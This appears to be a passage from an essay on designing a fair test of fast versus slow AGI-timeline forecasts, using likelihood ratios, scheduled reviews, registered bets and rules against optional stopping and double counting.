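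The non-arrival ratios depend mostly on the fast side's forecast, and the arrival ratios mostly on the slow side's, so each camp may be tempted to misstate the other's view. For example, Davidson's overall central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or about 5% per decade. Against that forecast, arrival within ten years would favour the fast hypothesis by about 18 to 1. But few people still hold that view, so the result would mostly count against an outdated forecast. A median of 30 years is closer to what experts surveyed in 2026 expected.

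### What intermediate results add

A judge who simply waited ten years for a ratio of 8 in favour of slow would be ignoring most of the available evidence. The retraining experiment could shift the ratio more than several years of waiting would. Suppose the fast side gives a 10% chance that an old recipe's gains from compute will shrink at larger sizes, and the slow side gives 40%. If the gains shrink, the experiment gives a ratio of 4 in favour of slow. Multiplying this by the 2.8 from five years without arrival gives about 11, which is higher than the 8 from ten years of waiting alone. If the gains hold up, the experiment gives a ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favour of fast, which reduces the 2.8 to 1.9.

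Multiplying is reasonable here because an old recipe's results don't depend on whether human-level AI has arrived. Many milestones do depend on it. Take the milestone of completing half of the sealed month-long tasks by year five, and assume that any human-level system would pass it. Suppose that in worlds where human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, the milestone is missed 60% of the time under the fast hypothesis and 70% of the time under the slow one. The chance of missing it is then

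- fast: 0.31 × 0.6 = 19%
- slow: 0.89 × 0.7 = 62%

Missing the milestone favours the slow hypothesis by a factor of 3.3. This already includes the factor of 2.8 for non-arrival, because AI can't miss the milestone unless human-level AI has also failed to arrive. Once non-arrival is counted, the miss adds only a factor of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2. A reader who began at even odds should give the fast hypothesis 23%. Multiplying 3.3 by 2.8 would count non-arrival twice, giving a factor of 9.3 and wrongly lowering the fast hypothesis to 10%.

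The general rule is to ask how probable each new result was under each hypothesis, given the evidence already counted. This rule also applies to results from related benchmarks.

The rule also applies from one review to the next. The original ratios of 1.5, 2.8 and 8 each cover the whole period since the threshold. A reader who updates at year two should multiply by only 1.9 at year five and by 2.8 at year ten, which gives 8 in total. Multiplying all three original ratios would give 34.

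### What to decide at each review

| Review | Question | Result that counts against the fast side | Result that counts against the slow side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Do inputs and measures behave as registered? | Compute reaches the registered level, but at most one of the five panel measures does | At least four of the five reach levels that only the fast side predicted |
| 5 years | Does capability respond to compute as each side predicted? | Retrained recipes gain much less from compute at larger sizes, despite having enough data | They keep gaining at the fast side's predicted rate, even on tasks where the slow side predicted a plateau |
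| 10 years | Is non-arrival strong evidence? | No system has passed the 50-occupation test ten years after the threshold | A system passed within three years of the threshold |

The first two reviews can go ahead even if compute hasn't reached the threshold. Only the third needs years of waiting after it.

At two years, the judge also checks the test itself. Costa lists what a forecast should fix in advance, including the benchmark version, the harness, the grader and the method for replaying old forecasts after a measurement changes. The judge should confirm that each is still in place or has a documented replacement, and count the systems that have both a compute estimate and a time horizon. If there are still only a handful, public data won't answer the five-year question, and the judge should fund the retraining experiment straight away. If compute has missed its registered level, only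 the forecast of inputs has failed.

Dated bets already exist that could serve as review questions. A forum post, *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, proposes several:

- By the fourth quarter of 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the big technology companies' AI spending have both doubled in a year.
- In mid-2027, the fastest training runs take a quarter of the time that equally large runs took 18 months earlier, without a major improvement in chip manufacturing.
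- By the end of 2027, each Nvidia H100 chip in use earns over $100,000 a year, up from about $10,000.

The first bet needs a rule for what happens if only one of the two figures doubles. That could realistically happen, because capital spending at four of the largest companies was up 84% in the third quarter of 2026. The second bet was meant to show that AI systems were speeding up software research without more hardware, but a commenter objected that companies could meet its terms just by building larger clusters. The designer should also drop any bet to which both sides give similar odds. The post acknowledges that its questions aren't independent.

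By five years, the judge should be able to compare compute with capability. If compute growth has slowed, the judge can also check whether growth in time horizons slowed too, as Whitfill and colleagues predict. The judge should allow for training time, because models released just after a slowdown may have used compute that the developer bought before it.

At ten years, the judge should calculate the ratio from the lags the two sides registered, counting only the years since compute reached the threshold. Suppose both sides agreed beforehand to count a ratio above 5 as strong evidence. Ten full years past the threshold without human-level AI would be strong evidence against a median lag of 3 years, but not against a median of 5. If compute reached the threshold four years into the test, the evidence wouldn't be strong against either lag, and the judge should say so rather than declare the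 claim refuted.

### Stopping early

If the test uses ordinary significance testing, checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look clear makes a false positive more likely. Rouder simulated researchers who checked after each observation, up to 25, and stopped as soon as they had a significant result. Their false-positive rate was 11.5% instead of the intended 5%.

Likelihood ratios are more robust to repeated checking. Rouder also simulated researchers who stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended at any given odds, the two hypotheses had produced the data in about that proportion, so the odds remained accurate. The chance of a misleading result also has a mathematical limit. If the slow hypothesis is exactly right, the ratio has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 in favour of the fast one, however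 often people check.

This protection depends on where the probabilities come from. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that only people whose starting probabilities adequately represent their real beliefs can rely on it fully. It can fail for people who choose probabilities for convenience, or who vary them to see whether a result holds up. Both apply here, because the medians of 3 and 30 years are convenient choices and the table of other medians varies them.

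For example, suppose the judge stops when non-arrival favours the slow hypothesis by a factor of 4, which takes 6.7 years. If the fast hypothesis is true and its median is 3 years, there is still a 21% chance of stopping this way. If the true median is 5 years, that chance is 40%, and the correct ratio at that point is only 2.2. Using the wrong median would distort a fixed-length test too, but stopping early also removes the later years in which human-level AI might have arrived.

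A cautious rule would end the test early only if the ratio passed 20 under every set of lags that the two sides had registered. With the original medians, non-arrival alone would take more than 14 years to push the ratio past 20, so stopping within ten would require other evidence, such as a clear result from the retraining experiment. If the money runs out first, the judge should publish the ratio so far and describe the test as unfinished. The verdict at ten years should stand, with no extra time for the losing side except to make up for agreed interruptions, and the judge should report any later results separately.

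### Reviewers who know the results so far

By the second review, everyone will know which side is ahead. Nobody can hide news about AI from the reviewers, but the organisers can limit how the reviewers use it. The people who decide doubtful outcomes shouldn't see the running ratio or know which side a given answer would help.

Reviewers will also want to add questions as AI changes. These questions are useful for the rest of the test, but they shouldn't change the score for earlier years. If a reviewer at year five adds a benchmark on which AI has already improved quickly, the reviewer has chosen that evidence because of its result. Only changes after a question enters the register should count.

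### Arrival through a new method

Human-level AI might arrive soon after the threshold because researchers found something new. Patel thinks today's models lack continual learning, the ability to improve on the job as an employee does, and he saw no obvious way to add it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person, for any white-collar work. The title of Patel's November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a move "from the age of scaling to the age of research".

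Suppose a third developer completes a run of 10^30 FLOP in 2031, a new learning method appears in 2032, and a system that uses it passes the 50-occupation test in 2033. Human-level AI would have arrived two years after the compute threshold was reached, as the fast-follow claim predicted. But the same dates would fit the view that ideas were the bottleneck and the right one happened to appear in 2032. The judge should therefore give separate verdicts on timing and cause.

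The method can even reverse what an early arrival shows. Suppose the scaling version of the claim says that 90% of early arrivals would use known methods, while the slow side says that only 10% would. For arrival within five years:

| How it arrives | Probability, if scaling is right | Probability, if slow is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods | 62% | 1.1% | 57 in favour of scaling |
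| A new method | 6.9% | 9.8% | 1.4 in favour of slow |

If the judge ignored which method produced human-level AI, they would report a ratio of 6.3 in favour of fast. Once the method is counted, arrival through known methods is overwhelming evidence for the scaling version, and arrival through a new method is weak evidence against it. Both sides should therefore register how likely they think each route is, along with their lags.

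After human-level AI arrives, experiments could help explain why it did. A laboratory could use the old method to train a system with as much compute as the new system used, and use the new method to train another with much less.

- If the old method also passes the 50-occupation test, known methods were enough and the scaling version was right.
- If the old method fails and the new one passes even with the compute of ten years earlier, the missing idea was the constraint.
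- If the old method fails and the new one needs compute near the threshold, human-level AI required both.

In the second case, the search version could still be right, because researchers may have needed years of large experiments to find a method that takes little compute to run. The judge would have to check the record of experiments to tell whether they did.
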